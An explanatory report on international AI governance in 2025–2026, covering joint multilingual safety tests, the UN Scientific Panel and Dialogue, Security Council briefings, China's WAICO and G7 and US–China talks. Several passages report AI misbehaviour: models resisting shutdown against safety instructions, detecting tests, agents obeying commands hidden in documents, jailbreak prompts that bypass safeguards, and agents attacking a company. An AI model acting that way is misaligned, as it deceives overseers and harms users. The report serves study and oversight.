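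The testers took 699 English prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The others covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and included some innocent requests. The institutes then used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results.

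Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model, acting as judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not and noted whether the tested model had refused. People working for the institutes then marked the answers in their own languages, and their marks replaced the judge model's wherever the two differed. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the differences affected the results.

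Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Both models' safeguards worked best against requests to violate intellectual property and worst against attempts to trick the models. In five languages, among them Malay and Telugu, answers sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

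These figures are rough. They come from a single run in each language, few people checked the answers, and two models do not represent the whole industry. The testers treated the results as secondary.

The institutes learned more about how to measure the same thing in different countries. A literal translation can spoil a test, for instance when an English name in a translated prompt produces a mixture of languages. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would seem impolite, so a judge looking for a flat "no" might miss a refusal. Some annotators changed their minds when they read the same prompt again. The institutes had to refine their definitions of safety during the work and add a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither verdict. The judge model was useful for a first pass, but humans had to check subtle cases.

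Two institutes could test the same model and report different levels of safety because one had a better translator or a stricter definition of refusal. Until they agree on such details, a severe-risk threshold shared by several countries would mean something different in each.

The third test applied some of these lessons to AI agents, which can use tools as well as write answers. The network published it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The testers used two judge models instead of one and also translated the instructions for the judges.

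*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 158 tasks assembled for the part on fraud and leaked information. In one type of task, an agent had to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would leave the password out or ask the user what to do. An agent that refused the whole job failed, so a model could not earn a high score by refusing everything. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

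In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide it presents as best practice. After the introduction, the guide starts with how to define an evaluation's purpose. The material is dry, but a regulator could use it, whereas "noting" a company's commitments gives a regulator very little.

### London, Washington and Beijing

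Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The new name emphasises misuse by criminals and hostile states. The institute seems to have continued its work on loss of control, since the Mythos test a year later dealt with a model acting without instructions.

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed more. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST says its aims include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". CAISI hosted the network's San Diego meeting, and NIST pointed out that the preliminary consensus there reflected much of CAISI's work. The US government evidently still sees some value in shaping how other countries measure AI.

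The United States has been less willing to take part in joint testing. Every other member of the network took part in the second and third joint tests, but the United States is not listed as a participant in either. In autumn 2026 it also declined to back a French proposal for a G7 group to test advanced models, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026).

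China is outside the network. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests in the second exercise, and no Chinese institute helped to decide what counted as a safe answer. If Chinese and western testers reached opposite conclusions about a model, they would have no agreed way to find out whether the model or one of the tests was at fault. China has a nominee on the panel for the International AI Safety Report, but the United States no longer backs the report. As a result, neither the report nor the network has the support of both countries that dominate frontier AI.

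### Do they still need the summits?

The report and the network could probably both survive without the summits, but the report would lose more. Its three main editions all came out shortly before a summit, which gave the writers a deadline and an audience of ministers. The original rules also called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit. The two updates in autumn 2025 show that the team can publish without a summit, though a report is easier to ignore when ministers are not about to discuss it.

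The network depends on the summits even less. Its members have met in San Francisco, Vancouver and San Diego. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, they also met in Seoul, where they continued drafting best practice outside any summit. They held discussions at the New Delhi summit too, but the network can run tests without a host country's invitation.

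National governments matter more than summits to both the report and the network. The institutes need budgets from their own governments and access to AI models, most of which are American. Summit commitments did not stop the White House from interrupting Britain's access in September 2026. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported a reversal in October, which did not require a summit either.

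Britain, which has the other key role, agreed in 2025 to provide the report's secretariat until governments found a long-term international home for it. A year later the British institute was still running it with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Because Britain also coordinates the network, a large cut to the institute's budget would probably damage both the report and the network more than cancelling the Geneva summit would.

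## The United Nations: a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all states

The International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes both rely on a small group of governments, while the United Nations includes nearly every state. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Diplomats in New York then spent several months negotiating the details, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

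### What resolution 79/325 allows

The outcome was resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so no government, including that of the United States, had insisted on one.

The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. Their work must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel's co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

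The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue), meets for up to two days a year alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

Neither body is allowed to deal with military AI. The UN must support them from existing resources, topped up by voluntary donations that donors must disclose. Neither can inspect a model, demand data from a company or oblige a government to do anything.

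### Forty experts from 37 countries

The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, with a balance of expertise, region and gender. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. The Assembly then appointed the members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

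The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the panel, and no other country has more than one. Eight members come from African countries, and others come from Iran, Israel and Russia. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

### What the preliminary report found

The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

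The panel's main worry is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or control it. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, and some detect when they are being tested. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

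Attackers can also turn agents against their users. In one set of experiments, attackers hid commands in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran the commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel argued that institutions built to oversee static models do not fit systems that act on their own.

The panel also found that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of these models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

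The panel believes access to a model does not solve this, because a country can use foreign AI without any say over its safeguards or how well it fits local needs. Benefits also depend on the systems around the technology. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening saved many from blindness because an existing care network could treat those who needed it.

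The evidence on jobs is less convincing. The panel compared a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with near-zero effects in Denmark, and concluded that institutions can change the outcome. That may well be true, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so part of the difference could come from comparing different groups.

The members did not always avoid policy advice. Their statement "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" is effectively a recommendation, and they also suggested that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres might help. Such advice is hard to avoid in a report meant to be useful to governments, but it gives a government that dislikes the findings easy grounds for complaint.

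### How it differs from the International AI Safety Report

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | UN General Assembly |
| Final say on the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Role of governments | Their nominees comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints the members |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
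| Main audience | Ministers at the AI summits | All UN members, at the UN Dialogue |

On severe risks, the panel's 40 members from 37 countries produced a text no blander than one would expect from a single chair with the last word. They wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is much blunter than anything in the New Delhi declaration five months earlier.

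But the panel members were not speaking for their governments, so the presence of two American scientists does not commit the US government to anything. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government, and no member has to agree with every point in it.

Although the 2026 safety report has a narrower scope, the two reports overlap a good deal on loss of control and on models that behave differently when tested. The panel's particular advantage is its standing. The General Assembly set it up and it has a Senegalese member, so for a minister in Senegal, citing it may count for more at home than citing a report that Britain commissioned.

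### Two days in Geneva

The first UN Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. Accounts of its size differ:

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| CADE, on the co-chairs' summary | More than 3,000 | 163 |
| Tammsaar's closing speech | More than 4,200 registered | Nearly 170 |
| EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |
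| FES, a German political foundation | Around 4,000 | More than 170 |

The higher figures most likely count people who registered, and the lower ones people who attended. Tammsaar said "registered" in the closing session, which the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcribes. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) repeats his total but calls it attendance, and FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) seems to round it. The lower figure in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* is safer to use, particularly since the UN also now gives the number of delegations as 163.

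Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the roughly 1,500 written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technology (ODET), sets them out.

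1. AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

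Delegations in the room would be unlikely to object to any of these. They are also the co-chairs' own observations. States did not negotiate the summary line by line, as they would a declaration, and the resolution gives it no force. Nothing in it would qualify for scoring under the Toronto method, which assesses summit promises.

The closing speeches showed the disagreements more clearly. Russia's deputy digital minister complained that developers, cloud providers and chip makers sometimes restrict access to their technology, and offered to share Russia's experience and work on joint projects. Romania wanted restraint where AI could be most destructive, and welcomed direct talks between the leading AI powers. The head of Current AI, the foundation launched at the Paris summit, wanted to discuss how to build AI in the public interest rather than how to govern it. She announced an open chatbot,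 due that week, that would use a Swiss model, Finnish computing power and Indian data.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, several civil society coalitions wanted the summary to include "red lines", meaning outright prohibitions. These would have covered biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, lethal uses of AI and systems that worsen chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas of convergence contains a prohibition. The mandate excludes military uses of AI, which would explain the omission of weapons, but not of surveillance or social scoring.

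UN agencies also launched an expanded online directory of their AI projects and training, where ministries looking for help can see what is on offer. The directory shows the UN how little its agencies coordinate. A UNESCO official said it listed 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and that only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one body.

### The American absence and the case for universality

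The United States did not attend. It had also missed the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country that pushed back at the time. Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, although the Dialogue has no authority to control AI.

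China strongly supported a global framework and argued that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". That position requires little of Beijing and appeals to developing countries, many of which share the complaint. Besides backing the UN effort, China was promoting WAICO, an AI organisation based in Shanghai.

Aneja and Gupta give the most thorough criticism of the Dialogue. They think it treats wider access to AI as good in itself and rarely names the companies and governments responsible for harm. The UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of these harms, so another forum for describing them adds little. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to set mandatory disclosure rules and red lines for those harms.

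Defenders of the Dialogue reply that equal standing is itself a result. The United Nations presented the Dialogue as the first time every country had a seat at the table on AI. López recalled a small country's delegate saying, "We are here not to be a footnote." This is a real change for the 118 countries outside the main discussions, which did not need an invitation from Britain, France or India to take part.

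Equal standing matters less on frontier AI, because taking part in the Dialogue gives El Salvador no influence over a Californian company whose government has stayed away. The Dialogue could achieve more by pursuing the least ambitious of Aneja and Gupta's proposals, which is to give regulators practical tools such as procurement standards and ways to report incidents. A health ministry does not need American consent to put a standard disclosure clause in its next contract for AI software. Large buyers could insist on the clause, and smaller ones would have a better chance of getting it accepted if they all used the same wording.

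### AI companies at the Security Council

The UN Security Council can pass resolutions on security matters that bind every member state, though the United States and China can each veto them. The Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2024. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a further round of meetings in September 2025.

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council to hear from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Altman warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported, and said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

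Amodei was more specific. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* lists his other proposals:

- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control;
- a system for notifying other countries of serious AI incidents.

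Incident notices look the most achievable, since the United States and China were already discussing their own system. Verification is much harder because it would require some access to companies' models or computing centres, and the United States has been reluctant even to take part in joint tests with allies.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. This went further than the company's written policy, under which it had promised since February only to consider a pause. Altman said that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he called the race "the product of choices" and urged governments to set binding international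 rules instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

Delangue complicated the case for tighter controls with an example of restrictions meant to stop attackers that had instead hindered a defender. Autonomous agents from OpenAI had attacked his company that summer, and it had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted.

The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also quotes him as saying AI "will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", which he gave as a reason not to stifle it. Because the United States has a veto, the Security Council is unlikely to impose rules on AI that Washington opposes, even if AI company executives sound alarmed.

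### New York in May 2027

The second UN Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The UN Scientific Panel is due to present its next annual report at the Dialogue.

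The new co-chairs have a harder job than López and Tammsaar had, because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

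Tammsaar closed the Geneva meeting by passing on a challenge to return with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles. The United States could prevent consensus on such a text or ignore it. An agreement without the United States could still cover training, languages and what governments require when they buy AI, since developing countries could act on these themselves. The next AI summit follows in Geneva in June, so diplomats could either build on whatever they agree in New York or negotiate nearly the same text twice in two months.

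## Shanghai: a city's conference and a new international organisation

On 17 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue closed in Geneva, Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai and announced a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with its seat in the city. WAIC is the most encouraging precedent for anyone planning a forum in a single city, because an event that the city hosts every year led to a treaty. However, that result depended heavily on China's national government.

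### From trade fair to diplomatic meeting

WAIC started in 2018, mainly as a place for companies to show products and find customers and investors, and it still serves that purpose. Before the ninth edition in 2026, Anadolu's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference* reported that more than 1,100 companies would exhibit over 3,000 products. The expected attractions included a new model from MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments.

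The conference took on a diplomatic role in 2024, when the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and issued the Shanghai Declaration. The declaration was a general, non-binding text on developing AI and keeping it safe, with the UN as the main channel for cooperation. A year later the conference produced an Action Plan for Global AI Governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in his keynote speech. In 2026 Xi attended for the first time. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of Kazakhstan also spoke.

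The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, followed up on the 2025 plan by using it as a baseline to track policies around the world for a year. But the centre's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) credits "strong support from national and Shanghai authorities" for its work. The centre describes its study as a survey of global trends and of China's contribution, whereas Toronto's analysts score each government on its promises.

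Two more action plans came out in 2026, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics. According to Tanner and colleagues, China's economic planning ministry released the first, which covers eight areas, including computing and security. The ministry also published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries, similar to the library India had launched in New Delhi.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 visitors, and representatives from 102 "countries and international organizations". The second figure combines states with other bodies. Only 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement that week. Thailand did not sign, although its prime minister was due to attend.

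### What the city does and what the ministries do

Tanner and colleagues list the Shanghai government and five national ministries as joint organisers of the 2026 conference. The ministries cover foreign affairs, economic planning, industry, education, and science and technology. The published accounts don't set out how the organisers divided the work, but the steps towards WAICO were national ones that Shanghai had no legal power to take. The premier proposed the organisation, the foreign minister signed the agreement, an assistant foreign minister met later signatories, and the national legislature approved ratification. China's government also holds the treaty documents.

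The city's part was more commercial, with the exhibition, the visitors and the local industry, which included 394 major AI companies in 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that when officials first proposed Shanghai as WAICO's seat, they cited its "first-mover advantage in AI" and said this would help gather expertise and resources from around the world.

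WAIC gives Shanghai's companies an annual audience of foreign ministers and buyers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 432 foreign speakers. WAICO should bring permanent staff and regular visits by officials. The city also gains prestige. Its vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the 2026 conference China's "first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector".

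It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the conference. Some of the deals might have, and the city's announcements concentrate on what the event brought in without comparing it with the cost. The permanent seat is the clearest gain, because it could have gone to another Chinese city.

### What exists and what is still a plan

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's founding document is a treaty, so signing it is only the first step. The table separates what governments had done by late November 2026 from what was still planned or uncertain.

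| | Done | Planned or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | Signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 | Whether it has entered into force |
| Members | 38 signatories; China has ratified and Russia has accepted | When the others will follow |
| Seat | Shanghai, fixed in the agreement | A working headquarters |
| Structure | A Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out | Voting rules and leadership |
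| Budget | No figure in the official accounts of the signing | Who pays, and how much |
| Activity | A first meeting, in Beijing | Training, joint research, technical standards and matching buyers with suppliers |

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July. Eight more followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

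China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting it later that month. Казаков reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) that Russia's foreign ministry would then notify China.

The agreement may already be in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date it takes effect. But the site gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still promising to turn WAICO into a functioning body, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

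China took less than a year to get from the proposal to the signing, then ratified the agreement in less than four months. The Council of Europe's convention has moved far more slowly, but China had an easier task. It was ratifying its own project, and WAICO's agreement mainly sets up a place to cooperate, which is less demanding for a government than the convention's human-rights duties.

Its tasks are clearest in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. WAICO has three priorities:

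- building AI capacity in developing countries, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching supply with demand, so that countries looking for AI systems can find partners and build open-source tools together;
- supporting the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact.

The founding principles mention safety and risk mitigation, but none of the three priorities would require anyone to test a frontier model or limit its release. With China as a member, WAICO could have worked seriously on severe risks, but its founders chose to start with other issues.

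So far WAICO has produced little beyond signatures. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official said some members liked the idea, but the newspaper does not report a decision. Another Iranian official used the meeting to condemn the military use of AI by the United States and Israel, a subject that the UN Dialogue's mandate excludes. The meeting's location in the capital is another sign that China's national government is in charge.

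### An equal voice for developing countries

China's argument starts from a complaint that many governments share. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), says that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that governance lags behind the technology. The UN's figure of 118 countries outside the major discussions supports the first point. Guterres gave WAICO a good deal of credibility by attending the signing. He told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

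The agreement also lets any state join, whatever its political system. A government that would never be invited to a summit of "like-minded" countries can therefore help to found the organisation. Thirteen of the 37 members that SESEC lists are African, including South Africa, which was missing from the Indian embassy's list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

SESEC relays a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and population. China alone makes up more than a third of that population, and SESEC's list of members does not include India or Nigeria, two of the largest developing countries. WAICO can reasonably claim to represent many developing countries, but hardly the developing world as a whole.

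There is also some evidence on capacity-building, though most of it concerns what has been offered. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries among the outcomes of the 2026 conference. How useful they are will depend on who fills them and whether graduates can find computers to work on in their home countries. At a forum during WAIC, a Cambodian researcher named shortages of infrastructure and culturally biased training data as two of the main obstacles, neither of which more training would remove.

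At the same forum, the Senegalese researcher Seydina Moussa Ndiaye argued that fair dialogue between countries of unequal capacity requires strengthening developing countries' ability to negotiate. This applies to WAICO too, where a seat on the Council gives a small country a say only if the voting rules allow it and its delegates understand the technical proposals well enough to object. SESEC's account of the agreement does not cover the voting rules or each member's contribution. If China pays most of the costs and supplies most of the experts, it could dominate the organisation even with only one vote.

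### A rival bloc, or a market for Chinese systems?

No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. Tanner and colleagues see China building "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance", and SESEC similarly sees WAICO as a product of the Global AI Governance Initiative that China launched in 2023. The members include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, which all have reasons to want technology that the United States cannot cut off. In his speech at WAIC, Xi criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* called this a clear rebuke of American policy.

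The membership as a whole looks less like a bloc. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa work closely with western governments, and Kenya belongs to the western-led network of testing institutes. The best counterexample is Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Governments like Kazakhstan's seem to be collecting offers from both sides, and nothing has yet forced them to choose. The United States and China have even agreed to a dialogue. WAICO would become more of a bloc if members started voting together at the UN or Washington made them choose.

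The commercial criticism is more persuasive, partly because it follows from WAICO's own tasks. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonised technical standards among WAICO's main functions. If the members agreed on a standard for hospital AI based on what Chinese suppliers already build, and a health ministry wrote it into its tenders, Chinese companies could bid at once, while their competitors would have to redesign their products first. After a few such purchases, the ministry's staff would be used to one family of systems and its data would be set up for those systems, so changing supplier would be expensive.

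The platform for matching supply and demand could have a similar effect. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities, so much of the supply would have to come from China. It compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Business Times says WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how countries use AI.

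This is still a forecast, because WAICO has no known standards or contracts that would show whether it favours Chinese companies. The emphasis on open-source tools weighs somewhat against this forecast, since a country that can download and alter a model depends less on its maker. A poor country may also gain from a Chinese system even if China gains too, particularly when the alternative is an American system that it cannot afford or is not allowed to buy. The test will come when a member wants to adopt a standard that suits its hospitals or schools better than it suits Chinese suppliers.

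### Why this conference grew into an organisation

WAICO could not have been set up without the national government's backing. Xi promoted it to other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in autumn 2025, and Chinese diplomats then had to persuade dozens of governments to sign. A mayor's office lacks the authority and the embassies to do this. The conference also served a policy that Beijing had adopted in 2023.

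China could probably have created WAICO without WAIC. SESEC notes that another new body, the World Data Organization, is based in Beijing, and describes Beijing and Shanghai as a pair of hubs for data and AI. The central government can evidently place an organisation in whichever city it chooses.

WAIC probably sped up the work. It takes place in Shanghai every July, so Li could propose an organisation at one edition and his government could aim to have an agreement ready for the next. A host in the AI summit series gets only one meeting. Many of the ministers who would sign were also coming to Shanghai anyway. The city had eight years of experience with large crowds, whereas New Delhi had to learn how to manage them during its summit.

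A city without this kind of national support could still copy parts of the model that don't require a treaty. It could hold its forum on the same dates each year, pay a local university to track what happened to the previous year's promises, and offer training places. Creating an intergovernmental organisation does require a treaty, so the city would need a foreign ministry willing to sponsor the organisation, and would then have to accept much of the ministry's agenda and guest list.

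## Smaller meetings in 2026: the G7, the United States and China, and the White House accord

WAICO brings together dozens of countries, but China is the only one with several companies building models near the frontier. A smaller meeting could include only the governments and companies that control the most capable systems. In theory, a few parties that can carry out their own promises should agree on more, and sooner, than 90 delegations can. The evidence from 2026 comes from the G7 summit in June, autumn talks between the United States and China, and an accord that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

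### The G7 at Évian

France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. It also invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

The leaders adopted nine declarations, and their clearest promises on AI concerned children. They want companies to build safety into products from the start, and they want chatbots to adapt their language to a child's age. Governments are to coordinate measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material and make their national rules more compatible. These promises are fairly practical because G7 governments can act on them through their own laws. Some members, including Britain, already had laws on children's safety online, which makes it harder to credit the summit with their later measures.

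The leaders also discussed supply chain security and incident sharing, in which governments tell each other about serious failures or misuse of AI. Tanner and colleagues report no commitment on either subject. More concrete work on supply chains followed a week later at the Pax Silica summit in Washington. Ten new partners joined, bringing the number of signatories to 24, and American officials previewed a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals. The system will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs.

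The Évian texts did not mention the G7's main AI project, the Hiroshima AI Process. The group started it in 2023 under Japan's presidency and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers can use a common framework, run by the OECD, to report how they follow the code, which makes their answers easier to compare. But reporting is optional, and the companies describe their own practices.

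G7 officials updated the framework in May, around a meeting of their digital ministers. It now draws on additional sources of data, and its supporters are encouraging companies to use the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents. If companies do, a regulator could tell whether two of them mean the same thing by a "serious incident". The leaders' silence a month later suggests that the process had become a lower priority for them. The scheme continues, though, because the OECD runs it between summits and companies are expected to use it to report on their New Delhi promises.

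### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials added AI to their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer, which gave the two governments a new reason to talk. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for warning each other about incidents. China published its own version the next day, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

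| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the two governments are describing the same technology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

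The two governments disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, presented the talks as part of a wider effort in which the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing can therefore present the dialogue as a step towards global governance of AI, which Washington has repeatedly rejected.

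The announcement also gave no starting date for the channel, no list of incidents that would justify using it and no description of what each side would share, according to the Greek technology news site InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

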